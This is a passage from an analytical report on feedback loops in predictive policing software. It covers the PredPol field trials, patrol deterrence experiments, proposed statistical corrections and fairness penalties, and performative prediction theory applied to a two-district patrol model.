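Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the higher crime in the model's squares. They divided arrests by recorded crimes and found a lower rate on algorithm days in Foothill (8.5 per cent against 14.9) and no significant difference in the other two divisions. The Foothill rate for algorithm days is based on 714 crimes in the model's squares, but Mohler and colleagues counted only 346 target crimes in the entire division on those days. Target crimes made up 55 per cent of reported crime in Los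 Angeles, so the division should have had about 630 crimes in total. The 714 crimes probably cover a longer period than the 62 algorithm days. The two sets of squares may still be comparable, but the percentages can't be the share of crimes during the trial that led to an arrest.

The study also could not have detected a feedback loop, because both methods drew on the same records. If officers recorded extra crime in a square on an algorithm day, that record was in the database the next morning for either method to use. Suppose a loop steadily raised one neighbourhood's share of arrests from 50 to 60 per cent during the trial. Algorithm days and analyst days were mixed at random throughout, so each group would average about 55 per cent, and the test would show no difference.

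The trial also lasted only 172 days in Foothill, so even on the last day, more than half of the year of records used for the forecast dated from before the trial. And the model used only burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, so a drug arrest in one of its squares didn't affect the next forecast. To look for drift, researchers would have to assign whole divisions to one method or the other for years and check whether patrols became more concentrated in the divisions that used the model.

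### Isaac's reanalysis

In his dissertation, Isaac re-examined the arrests and argued that the software had increased the arrests of Black residents. In Foothill, 41 per cent of arrests during the trial were for "quality of life" offences, such as loitering and drug possession, and fewer than 11 per cent were for property crime. Quality-of-life offences made up 36.5 per cent of arrests in Southwest and 34.9 per cent in North Hollywood. Officers went to the squares because of burglary forecasts, but burglary would have accounted for only a small part of the arrests they made.

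PredPol's inputs in the trial left out these discretionary offences. If the department had used all its incidents as inputs, the model's squares would have supplied nearly twice as many arrests as the analysts' squares, and the next forecasts would have drawn on those arrests.

Isaac's statistical case is weaker. He converted the arrests inside the squares into rates per 100,000 residents of each racial group and found a significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days. But the same people live in a division on both kinds of day, so dividing by population cannot change the ratio of arrests between them. The test appears to reach significance because it treats the rates as counts. If a division has 6,000 Black residents, 2 arrests become a rate of 33 and 9 arrests become a rate of 150. Treating these rates as 33 and 150 separate arrests greatly overstates the statistical significance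 of the difference.

He also compared monthly arrest rates before and after each division began using PredPol. This is the only evidence from Los Angeles that follows arrests over time. In the quarter of neighbourhoods with the most recorded crime, the arrest rate for Black residents rose by 47.5 per cent in Foothill, 38 per cent in Southwest and 55.5 per cent in North Hollywood. A loop would produce this kind of concentration, but so would a decision by commanders to make more arrests in high-crime areas. Isaac had no divisions without the software for comparison. The figures also seem to contain an error. He gives the same monthly rates for Foothill and North Hollywood, rising from 427 to 644 arrests per 100,000 residents, but that is a 51 per cent increase, which matches neither division's percentage.

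### What PredPol's customers did with the forecasts

Journalists at The Markup have since compared PredPol's forecasts from ordinary use by 38 American police agencies between 2018 and early 2021 with census data on residents of the targeted areas. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher share of white residents. In 27, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher share of low-income households.

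Some places received forecasts almost constantly. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an assault at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. (PredPol replied that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions.)

The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that neighbourhoods received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's comparison cannot show whether he was right, since it has no independent measure of crime. It also adds up each agency's forecasts over the whole period, so it cannot show whether forecasts became more concentrated from month to month, as they would in a feedback loop. Each forecast has a date and location, so researchers could check for this using the same files. They would still have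 to separate the effect of patrols from real changes in crime.

Studying the effects of predictive policing requires knowing where officers went. PredPol's software recorded when officers entered a predicted square and how long they stayed, which the company called "dosage". The Markup made more than 100 public records requests to 43 agencies for this and other data, but only two agencies supplied any dosage records. Police in Portage, Michigan, sent two days' worth out of nearly three years. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2 per cent of the predictions, though the log may have been incomplete.

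If the Plainfield figure is even roughly right, the forecasts hardly affected patrols there, so the loop had little chance to operate. Other departments also seem to have made little use of the software. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the predictions on to individual officers. The Los Angeles inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations, though they sometimes stayed for over an hour. The Markup also found only weak correlations between the number of predictions for an area and the number of arrests there. Simulations in which officers always follow the forecasts may therefore greatly overstate the loop's strength in departments like these. They are a better guide to the Los Angeles trial, in which officers patrolled each square for about half an hour a day.

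A follow-up article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), checked 23,631 of the Plainfield predictions from 2018 against crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under half a per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. These predictions were for places that police had not patrolled, so deterrence cannot explain the misses.

The Plainfield rate is less damning than it sounds, because crime in any one block during any one shift is rare. In the Southwest silent test, the model chose 40 squares a day for 117 days, or 4,680 in all, and 46 crimes occurred in them. That is about one crime for every 100 predictions, even though any of three crime types counted as a success. Squares placed at random would have captured about one crime in 500. Judging the software would require knowing how well random squares or an analyst's choices would have done in Plainfield.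 Still, the low success rate means that an officer sent to a square will hardly ever find the predicted crime in progress, and anything the officer records there will usually be something else.

### Experiments on deterrence

Patrols can also lower the count by preventing crime. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested whether a department could achieve this with modest resources. They used HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol that combined crime records with data on housing, land use and population. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions:

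- normal policing, with no access to the software;
- telling officers at roll call which squares the software had picked;
- the same, plus a marked car that patrolled only those squares;
- the same, plus an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers instead of the marked one.

The patrols ran for eight hours a day, targeting property crime for three months and violent crime for another three. With the marked car, property crime in the squares was 31 per cent lower than expected, and 40 per cent lower in the eight hours after the car left. Ratcliffe and colleagues found no meaningful reduction in the other conditions, and some results for violent crime were the opposite of what they expected. So few crimes happen in squares this small that the experiment had little statistical power, and the 31 per cent estimate is imprecise.

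Ratcliffe and colleagues included the unmarked car because officers who go unnoticed have a better chance of seeing an offence. Officers in an unmarked car can therefore discover crime with little visible presence to deter offenders, whereas a marked car may scare offenders away before there is anything to record. If the difference in Philadelphia is real, a department could strengthen or weaken the loop by changing which type of car it sends, even if the forecasts stay the same.

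*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) provides larger numbers, from a year-long trial with Pittsburgh's police that began in November 2017. Each week the researchers selected the map squares with the highest forecasts of homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Half were chronic hot spots, identified by a simple 12-month average, and half were temporary ones, where a neural network predicted a flare-up. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in two and told officers about the hot spots in only one half. They chose the starting half at random and switched halves every week. The hot spots in the other half served as controls.

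Hot spots on the officers' list got about 13 patrols a week and the controls about two. Serious violent crime was 25.3 per cent lower in the patrolled hot spots, a difference of 24 crimes, which implies roughly 71 against 95. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 16 trials. Fitzpatrick and colleagues got a clearer result from a regression on the number of patrols, which was not randomised. They found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring squares. Only foot patrols had a significant effect, which seems at odds with the results for marked cars in Philadelphia, but the Pittsburgh car patrols lasted only about five minutes each.

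Pittsburgh officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each one. Two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances, and two were for minor drug offences that the officers came across themselves, or about one for every 12,000 patrols. Department policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, whereas the Los Angeles officers had been free to police whatever they saw. The two cities counted arrests differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that instructions to officers probably matter a great deal. Pittsburgh officers may also have written up incidents without making an arrest, which the count would not include.

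### When deterrence outweighs discovery

Whether a patrol raises or lowers the number of records depends on three quantities. Let

- r be the share of crimes that enter the records without a patrol;
- s be the share of the remaining crimes that officers discover when they patrol;
- d be the share of crimes that the patrol deters.

A patrol then multiplies the number of records from a square by

(1 − d) × [1 + s(1 − r)/r]

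The part in square brackets is the recording ratio. The records fall if d exceeds 1 − 1/(recording ratio). The table applies this to three types of crime, with invented but plausible values of r and s. The last column assumes that patrols deter a quarter of offences, which is close to the reduction in Pittsburgh.

| Crime | Recorded without a patrol (r) | Others discovered by a patrol (s) | Recording ratio | Deterrence needed for records to fall | Change in records if a quarter are deterred |
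|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% | 1% | 1.01 | 1% | 24% fewer |
| Assault | 45% | 5% | 1.06 | 6% | 20% fewer |
| Drug possession | 1% | 5% | 5.95 | 83% | 4.5 times as many |

Even slight deterrence removes more burglaries and assaults from police records than discovery by patrols adds. But patrols would have to stop more than four-fifths of drug possession offences before the number recorded fell, because when only one offence in a hundred reaches the police, finding a few of the other 99 multiplies the recorded total.

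The field experiments measured the whole product directly by comparing recorded crime in similar squares with and without the extra patrols. The product was about 0.83 for property crime in the Southwest Division, 0.75 for serious violent crime in Pittsburgh, and 0.69 for property crime with Philadelphia's marked cars. Each estimate is uncertain, but all three are below one. The best available evidence therefore suggests that patrols reduce recorded crime in the places they visit, at least for crimes that victims usually report. The Oakland simulation assumed the reverse for drug offences, and none of these experiments contradicts that assumption because none measured recorded drug crime.

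How officers spend their time can change how much crime is recorded, even for crimes with victims. In Brooklyn Park, recorded crime rose after officers worked closely with residents, apparently because people reported more. The Pittsburgh officers also had orders to engage with residents, yet recorded violence fell. Most people probably report a robbery or a serious assault whether or not they know the local officer, so reporting had less room to increase.

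Deterrence prevents a runaway loop, but it does not make the records an accurate measure of underlying risk. Suppose two squares would have 10 and 9 burglaries a year without extra patrols, and victims report all of them. The department patrols the first square and deters a fifth of its burglaries, so the records show 8 and 9. The forecast now ranks the second square higher because the model counts the patrol's effect as a fall in the first square's underlying risk. If the patrol moves to the second square, burglary in the first goes back up and the ranking eventually reverses, so patrols alternate between the squares instead of concentrating in one.

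A department that combines types of crime in one forecast, as nearly all of PredPol's customers did, can lose this protection quickly. With the values in the table, and if patrols deter a quarter of all crime, a square's burglary records fall by 24 per cent while its drug records rise 4.5-fold. The square's total records rise if drug incidents made up more than about 7 per cent of them originally. Burglary could therefore fall while the feedback loop kept sending patrols to the same squares.

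### The missing patrol data

Researchers could settle much of this by collecting four kinds of data together over several years: the position of every patrol car and foot patrol, the forecast officers received each day, the crime records, and whether a member of the public reported each offence or an officer discovered it. They could then calculate how many incidents officers discover per hour of patrol in each square, and check whether those incidents raise the square's rank in the next day's forecast. Mohler and colleagues relied on officers to log their own visits. They recommended satellite tracking of cars for later work, partly because it would show where officers go when they are not following a forecast.

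Location logs alone would not show how patrols affect crime records, because commanders send more patrols to places where they expect more crime. Some patrols have to be assigned at random. The Pittsburgh design already provides this, because swapping the halves gave each zone both heavily patrolled and ordinary weeks, and the researchers had counts of patrols in both. Fitzpatrick and colleagues used the design to measure serious violent and property crime. A comparison of recorded drug and disorder offences in the same squares could be used to estimate the net effect of patrols on the records that the loop is supposed to inflate.

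Measuring the net effect of patrols on serious violent crime to within about 10 per cent would take much longer, because researchers would need about 770 recorded crimes in the patrolled squares and as many in the controls. Pittsburgh recorded fewer than 100 in each group in a year, so the experiment would have to run for about nine years, or for one year in nine similar cities. Researchers could detect a fivefold increase in drug records far sooner.

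PredPol's software collected part of the necessary data by logging officers' visits for dozens of departments, along with the forecasts that had prompted them. When The Markup asked for those logs, many agencies refused, saying they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access them.

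## Correcting the records for where police were sent

A department that knows how often it patrols each district can correct its crime records before they reach the forecasting software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* proposes such a correction and shows that it prevents runaway feedback in the urn model. The proof covers two districts and an officer who records crime without bias. Real departments have hundreds of places to patrol and seldom know exactly where their officers went. Other researchers have tried different methods, which also have drawbacks.

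### Discarding some of the discoveries

In the uncorrected urn, the number of new records from a district depends on its crime rate multiplied by its share of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues remove the second factor by having the department draw a second ball from the urn after each discovery and add the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. A discovery in A therefore enters the records with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and a discovery in B with a probability equal to A's share.

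Let x be A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a visit to A or to B leads to a discovery. On any day,

- the chance of a new record from A is x × a × (1 − x);
- the chance of a new record from B is (1 − x) × b × x.

Both expressions contain x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio a to b however the department divides its patrols. With T balls in the urn, the average daily change in A's share is

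x(1 − x)[a − (a + b)x]/(T + 1)

This is positive when x is below a/(a + b) and negative when x is above it, so the share moves towards a/(a + b), the true ratio. With discovery rates of 11 and 10 per cent, A ends up with 52.4 per cent of the patrols instead of nearly all of them.

Suppose both districts have a rate of 10 per cent but A gets 90 per cent of the patrols. Over 1,000 days the officer discovers 90 crimes on 900 visits to A and 10 crimes on 100 visits to B. The department then keeps 10 per cent of the discoveries from A and 90 per cent of those from B. This evens out the records at nine discoveries from each district, but it discards 82 of the 100 discoveries.

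The loss is worse when the starting records are very lopsided. In the Oakland pair with 609 and 7 records, the officer would at first discover more than three crimes a day, but the correction would keep only about one record every two weeks. If the department never deleted old records, the first area would still get about 85 per cent of the patrols after 1,000 days, although its true share is 61 per cent. Ensign and colleagues' simulation deletes old records daily, which removes the initial imbalance faster, and its shares appeared to reach the true values.

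### Weighting instead of discarding

A department can avoid this waste by keeping every discovery and dividing each one by the probability that a patrol was sent to its district. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it when some households are more likely than others to be in the sample. In the 90–10 example, each discovery in A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 crimes, and each discovery in B counts as 10. Both districts then total 100 crimes, the number the officer would have found on average in each by visiting it every day.

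The two methods agree on average because the weights are proportional to the filter's probabilities of keeping a record. The weights are 1/x for A and 1/(1 − x) for B. Multiplying both by x(1 − x) gives 1 − x for A and x for B, which are the filter's probabilities. Weighting is less noisy because it uses all the discoveries.

Ensign and colleagues expect their repair to generalise to more than two districts, but the two-ball rule does not. Suppose three districts have crime in the ratio 3:2:1. If the department keeps a discovery whenever the second ball has a different colour, the patrol shares settle at 60, 40 and 0 per cent instead of 50, 33 and 17, so the third district loses its patrols despite having a sixth of the crime. To get the right shares, the department must keep each discovery with a probability inversely proportional to the district's share of patrols.

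Reports from the public need separate treatment because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. If the department filters only the discoveries and gives reports a weight of w, the average number of new records per day is a[w + (1 − w)x(1 − x)] from A and b[w + (1 − w)x(1 − x)] from B. The bracketed factor is the same for both districts, so the ratio is again correct. Ensign and colleagues also count reports from the unvisited district at full weight. In their model, either step alone is enough, and the two together overcorrect. With equal weights, the busiest Oakland area would settle at 55.2 per cent of the patrols instead of 56.7. An error this small is easy to miss on a chart, and Ensign and colleagues describe their simulations as appearing to converge to the true rates.

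### The test on PredPol

Since the correction changes only the records, a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with PredPol's published algorithm and the Oakland data. On each simulated day, the program trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two areas. The officer went to one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to its predicted rate, and the filter then determined whether that day's discoveries entered the data. The researchers ran 300 year-long simulations for each pair of areas.

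Without the filter, PredPol's patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true shares. With the filter, they centred on the true shares but remained noisy. A real city gets only one run, so a correct average over 300 runs does not guarantee that its patrols will be close to the true shares.

The test also replaced PredPol's ranked list with a weighted coin toss. With a ranked list, a department with one patrol might send it to A every day. B's share of the patrols would then be zero, so the filter would discard every discovery the officer made and the forecast would receive none.

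### Where the correction breaks down

The correction needs accurate patrol probabilities. Suppose a department believes from its forecasts that A gets 90 per cent of the patrols, but officers often ignore the list and A really gets 70 per cent. If A and B both have a crime rate of 10 per cent, officers discover 70 crimes in A and 30 in B over 1,000 days. The filter keeps 7 of the crimes in A and 27 of those in B, so B now appears to have almost four times as much crime. Few departments could rule out this kind of error, given how little The Markup found in their patrol logs.

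Small patrol probabilities make the estimates unreliable, even when the department knows the probabilities exactly. If B gets 1 per cent of the patrols, each discovery there has a weight of 100. Over 1,000 days the officer visits B about ten times and makes one discovery on average. The true figure is 100 crimes, but there is a 37 per cent chance that the officer finds nothing and the estimate is zero. There is also a 26 per cent chance that the officer makes two or more discoveries and the estimate is at least 200. To reduce the standard error to 10 per cent, the department would need about 100 discoveries in B, which would take some 270 years of patrols.

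If police never patrol a place, no weight can correct its records, because there are no discoveries to multiply. Some patrols must therefore go to places that the forecast would not choose. Statisticians call this exploration, and it takes more patrols as the number of places grows. Suppose a division has 1,000 squares and 20 patrols a day, and sends one of the 20 to a random square. Each square then gets a random visit about once every 2.7 years. If one visit in ten led to a discovery, these visits would produce about one discovery per square every 27 years. The department could pool squares into larger districts, but it would then lose the block-level detail it bought the software for.

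The correction also doesn't help with other kinds of biased data. In the earlier example, where residents of the busiest Oakland area report crime half as often as those of the second, the filter only moves the busiest area's share of the patrols from 44.1 to 43.9 per cent, still far from the true 56.7. Missing reports need separate methods. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) fits an earthquake-type crime model to incomplete data using reporting rates from Bogotá, but few cities have a survey that could supply such rates.

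The correction also leaves officers' own bias in the data. If two districts have equal crime but officers are twice as likely to write up an offence in A, the corrected urn sends two-thirds of patrols to A. That is better than the uncorrected urn, which sends nearly all of them there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail when recorded crime no longer tracks true crime.

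### Learning from the crimes officers miss

*Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), by the same researchers, tries to replace the forecast instead of repairing its data. It treats patrol planning as a problem of learning from incomplete results. Every day, a department divides k officers among d regions, and each officer can catch one crime. The aim is to minimise uncaught crimes, which the department never sees.

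A department can't see the crimes it missed, but it can compare plans by counting the officers who caught nothing. Suppose three regions have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, each officer can catch one crime, and the department sends 1, 3 and 0 officers. They catch two crimes and miss five, and two officers are idle. If the department had sent 2, 1 and 1 officers, they would have caught four crimes and missed three, with nobody idle. The second plan lowers both missed crimes and idle officers by two. Missed crimes equal total crimes minus crimes caught, and idle officers equal total officers minus crimes caught, so each additional crime caught lowers both counts by one.

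The guarantee limits regret, the number of crimes missed beyond those that the best fixed plan would have missed. Over T days, regret grows no faster than kd√(kT), up to a constant, whatever the pattern of crime. The average regret per day therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With k = 40 officers and d = 250 neighbourhoods, roughly the size of the Baltimore simulation, and a constant of one, the bound is too loose to be useful until about 2.5 million days have passed. The algorithm may do much better than its bound. If residents reported every crime, the bound would be about a third as large. The researchers leave open the realistic case in which residents report only some crimes.

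In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) replace the proportional standard with a fairness condition that people who commit the same crime in different districts have nearly the same chance of being caught. They also show that exploration can require a very large number of officers. To guarantee very strict equality without assuming anything about how crime varies from day to day, the department must at some point send each district at least half as many officers as the district has residents.

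The demand becomes manageable if daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. Its only parameter is the average, so officers can estimate the crimes they miss from the ones they catch. If a lone officer finds at least one crime on 63 per cent of days, the district must average about one crime a day. At 95 per cent of days, the average must be about three. The algorithm updates these averages every day and chooses the best fair plan for them. If that plan would leave a district with no officers, it repeats the previous plan instead. With this safeguard, its plans converge to the best fair one without wasteful exploration.

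Elzayn and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 Philadelphia police districts with 564 reported incidents a day. With 500 officers, it came close to the best fair plan well within 2,000 simulated days. They conclude that fairness there usually means losing few discoveries. With 400 officers, the department loses none if it allows the chance of being caught to differ by up to four percentage points between districts. With 50 officers, it loses none if the allowed gap is ten points, but this result is less impressive because 50 officers can catch only about 9 per cent of the crimes, so a ten-point gap would allow one district to have almost no enforcement.

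These results assume that officers always find the offenders in their district and that patrols do not change the amount of crime. If officers stopped people at random, equal treatment would require patrols in proportion to population, regardless of crime. In the worst case, police in a city with 21 equal districts would then make only a twenty-first as many discoveries as they could by sending every officer to one district. Assigning at least one officer to each district is realistic for 21 districts but not for thousands of map squares.

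### Penalising unequal patrols

Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), changed the ETAS model itself. Two of the paper's five authors co-founded PredPol. A program normally chooses the model's parameters to maximise the log-likelihood L, a measure of how well they explain past crimes. The revised version maximises

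L − χF

where F adds up the squared differences between racial groups in patrols per resident, and χ sets how heavily those differences count. The model also takes account of the racial make-up of each area, so that it has a way to move patrols between groups.

The researchers fitted both versions to Indianapolis crime data from 2012 and used them to choose 50 squares for each day of 2013. Under the ordinary model, Black residents got 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per head as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. The penalty made patrol per head nearly equal across the groups, although Black and Hispanic residents still got 20 to 35 per cent more for assault and burglary. But the ordinary model scored 30 to 250 per cent higher on an accuracy index. The penalised model still captured at least six times as much crime as random squares would have.

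Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, expects a similarly large loss from applying the limit to the patrol plan instead of the model. In his hypothetical example, full equality cuts the total from 30 crimes to 17. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes such estimates, but its tests compare outcomes for individuals, not places. Part of the measured loss may not be real, because the Indianapolis index counts recorded crimes. If the police recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, moving patrols elsewhere would lower the score even if the patrols then matched true crime better. Mohler and colleagues concede this for records based on biased arrests. They also warn that if minority residents really are victims more often, the penalty takes protection away from them.

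A fairness penalty does not remove the feedback loop, because the model still learns from whatever its patrols record. The gap in recorded crime between two neighbourhoods with the same racial make-up can therefore grow while the totals for each racial group remain equal.

### What police forces use

No police force is publicly known to have adopted the filter, the learning algorithms or the fairness penalty. A tool in Chicago did choose at random which high-crime areas to show officers, and researchers used this to measure how closely districts followed the tool. This random choice could not have corrected the records of areas that were never listed as high-crime.

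Vendors have chosen the simpler remedy of leaving out most incidents that police discover themselves. ResourceRouter, the patrol software that SoundThinking built from HunchLab, mainly models serious crimes that victims usually report. In its *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2023), SoundThinking rules out most minor offences and promises not to "allow the crime model to create its own data". Police in Worcester, Massachusetts, say their version uses crime data from the public and not calls that officers initiated, according to *What is ResourceRouter?*, an article in the local newsletter Worcester Sucks. If that is accurate, the direct loop is gone, but the forecasts still reflect differences in how often people report crime.

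SoundThinking has also tested a way to reduce racial bias. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, removed inputs that correlated with race, such as poverty and median income, from the models of four unnamed police agencies, and accuracy barely changed. Two of the five researchers work for the company. The researchers did not report whether patrol locations changed, and they acknowledge that the remaining inputs might carry the same information and lead to patrols in the same places. They think the filter is compatible with their method but doubt that it applies to inputs such as weather or the location of bars, which do not come from police activity.

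### The case for withdrawal

The filter and similar corrections aim to send patrols where crime is. Ensign and colleagues defend this aim in a footnote, arguing that a department with exactly enough officers to stop all crime would succeed by matching patrols to crime. Opponents of these systems object that this reasoning ignores the harm patrols can do. Semsar and colleagues summarise the legal scholar Michelle Alexander's argument that police use aggressive tactics in Black neighbourhoods that would be politically impossible in white ones. Patrols that reassure white residents can therefore cause fear and instability elsewhere. On this view, accurate records would only direct the harm more precisely, and the right response is to withdraw the patrols.

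Drug possession is the clearest case. A perfect correction in Oakland would spread drug patrols across the city in proportion to drug use. That would subject more people in wealthy districts to searches without protecting anyone from theft or violence. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that predictive algorithms should be presumed illegitimate when they make decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The argument therefore covers patrol maps only in part.

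Withdrawing patrols can also harm residents. In Pittsburgh, serious violence was about a quarter lower in the patrolled hot spots. Mohler and colleagues note that poor Black and Hispanic areas often have too little of the kind of policing residents want, because officers hurry from one call to the next. In 2015, after protests over Freddie Gray's death from injuries he suffered in custody, Baltimore's police pulled back for about a month, and homicides and shootings rose sharply. But looters had also taken large amounts of drugs from about 30 pharmacies and clinics, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of patrols.

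A department can also stop using the software without withdrawing the patrols. If it goes back to density maps, it keeps the feedback loop, as the Baltimore simulation suggests. For drug possession, dropping both the software and the patrols seems justified, since hardly any department could carry out the correction the forecasts need. The case for withdrawing patrols is weaker for burglary and robbery, because patrols appear to prevent some of these crimes and officers add few records by discovering them. Departments would still lose little by dropping the software, since it made little difference in the Los Angeles trial.

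## Performative prediction and how the policing loop fits it

Economists debated forecasts that change what they predict long before police departments had forecasting software. Machine learning researchers now study the problem as performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges, and the two-district policing loop is simple enough to check against it by hand. The loop meets the condition when enough records come from the public, but not when every record comes from a patrol.

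### From economic forecasts to machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins its history with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that people would change their plans in response to a forecast from an authoritative source, and the new plans would alter the outcome. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a related case, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

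In 1954, three economists answered Morgenstern by asking when a forecast could still come true after people had reacted to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections. Suppose a candidate would win 30 per cent of the vote if the published forecast put her at zero, and every two points added to the forecast gain her one point from voters who like to back a winner. A forecast of 50 per cent then produces a vote of 55 per cent, but a forecast of 60 per cent comes true.

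Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows a published forecast ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous, at least one such forecast exists, because the graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left side of the unit square to the right side, and it must meet the diagonal where R(ŷ) = ŷ. This holds even when people react against the forecast. The proof doesn't show a pollster how to find a forecast that will come true, and the resulting outcome may be one nobody wants.

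The idea changed economics, but statisticians and machine learning researchers kept assuming that predictions have no effect on the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction*. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologise" carries out an action instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

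The policing studies came out before this framework, but there is little sign that they inspired it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who both worked on the 2020 paper, trace the framework's origins to economics. Their survey cites *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* only twice, both times briefly, once among concerns about fairness and once in a list of studies on the social effects of prediction. These citations are enough to call policing an example of performative prediction.

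### Two standards for a good model

Ordinary supervised learning finds the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, or error, on data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which is the distribution of the data after the model with parameters θ is deployed. A standard example is a bank's credit model. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the pattern of defaults depends on which model the bank uses.

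Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D. A model can then be good in two ways.

- A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. No other model has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)).
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models, once each is judged on the data that it would itself produce. This quantity is the performative risk.

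Stability and optimality coincide when the model does not affect the data. Otherwise, a model may be stable but far from optimal, or optimal but not stable. Stability is much easier to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a developer can deploy one model, collect data and see whether any other model fits the data better. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

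Most organisations deal with shifting data by retraining. In the idealised version, the developer deploys model θₖ, collects data from D(θₖ), and picks the best fit to those data as θₖ₊₁. If this process settles on a model, that model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining returns the same model.

### When retraining settles down

Whether retraining settles depends on how much the data change when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models, the distance between the resulting distributions is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. They use the Wasserstein distance between distributions, which is the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. For yes-or-no data, this is the difference between the two distributions' shares of yeses.

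Two properties of the loss also matter. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The number β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The theorem states that if

ε < γ/β

there is exactly one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

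The proof compares what happens after a developer deploys two different models whose parameters are a distance s apart.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the resulting data distributions are at most εs apart.
2. This difference in the data can change the slope of the average loss by at most βεs.
3. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, a change of that size in the slope moves the best fit by at most βεs/γ.

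If εβ/γ is below 1, the two retrained models are closer together than the two deployed ones were. Each round brings them closer, so retraining converges to the same model wherever it starts. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that this guarantee requires all three assumptions, on sensitivity, curvature and smoothness, though retraining may still converge in a particular case when one of them fails.

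### The two districts as a worked example

The policing loop can be written in these terms with the assumptions of the urn model. This is a worked example, not a published result. Let the model be a single number t, the share of recorded crime that it predicts for district A. The department sends the same share of its patrols there. Officers discover a crime on a fraction a of visits to A and a fraction b of visits to B. Out of all discoveries, A's share is then

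G(t) = ta/(ta + (1 − t)b)

Each record counts as 1 if it comes from A and 0 if it comes from B, and the loss is the squared difference between this number and t. The average minimizes squared loss, so retraining replaces t with G(t). A patrol plan is stable when G(t) = t, the same equation as in the 1954 argument about forecasts that come true.

For this loss, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. The sensitivity ε is the steepest slope of G. When A has more crime, the slope is steepest at t = 0, where it equals a/b. The steepest slope is above 1 whenever the crime rates differ and exactly 1 when they are equal, so a loop fed only by discoveries never meets the condition.

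If the rates are equal, G(t) = t and every patrol plan is stable, including the self-confirming 60–40 split from Harcourt's arithmetic. If the rates differ, each retraining multiplies the ratio of A's patrols to B's by a/b, and the plan moves towards one extreme. All four cases in the table start at 60 per cent and assume each retraining uses only data collected under the latest plan.

| Retrainings | Equal rates | 11% and 10% | Oakland rates, 3.69 and 2.82 | Equal rates, half the weight on reports |
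|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 62.3% | 66.2% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 70.7% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 79.6% | 95.7% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 94.2% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| True share | 50% | 52.4% | 56.7% | 50% |

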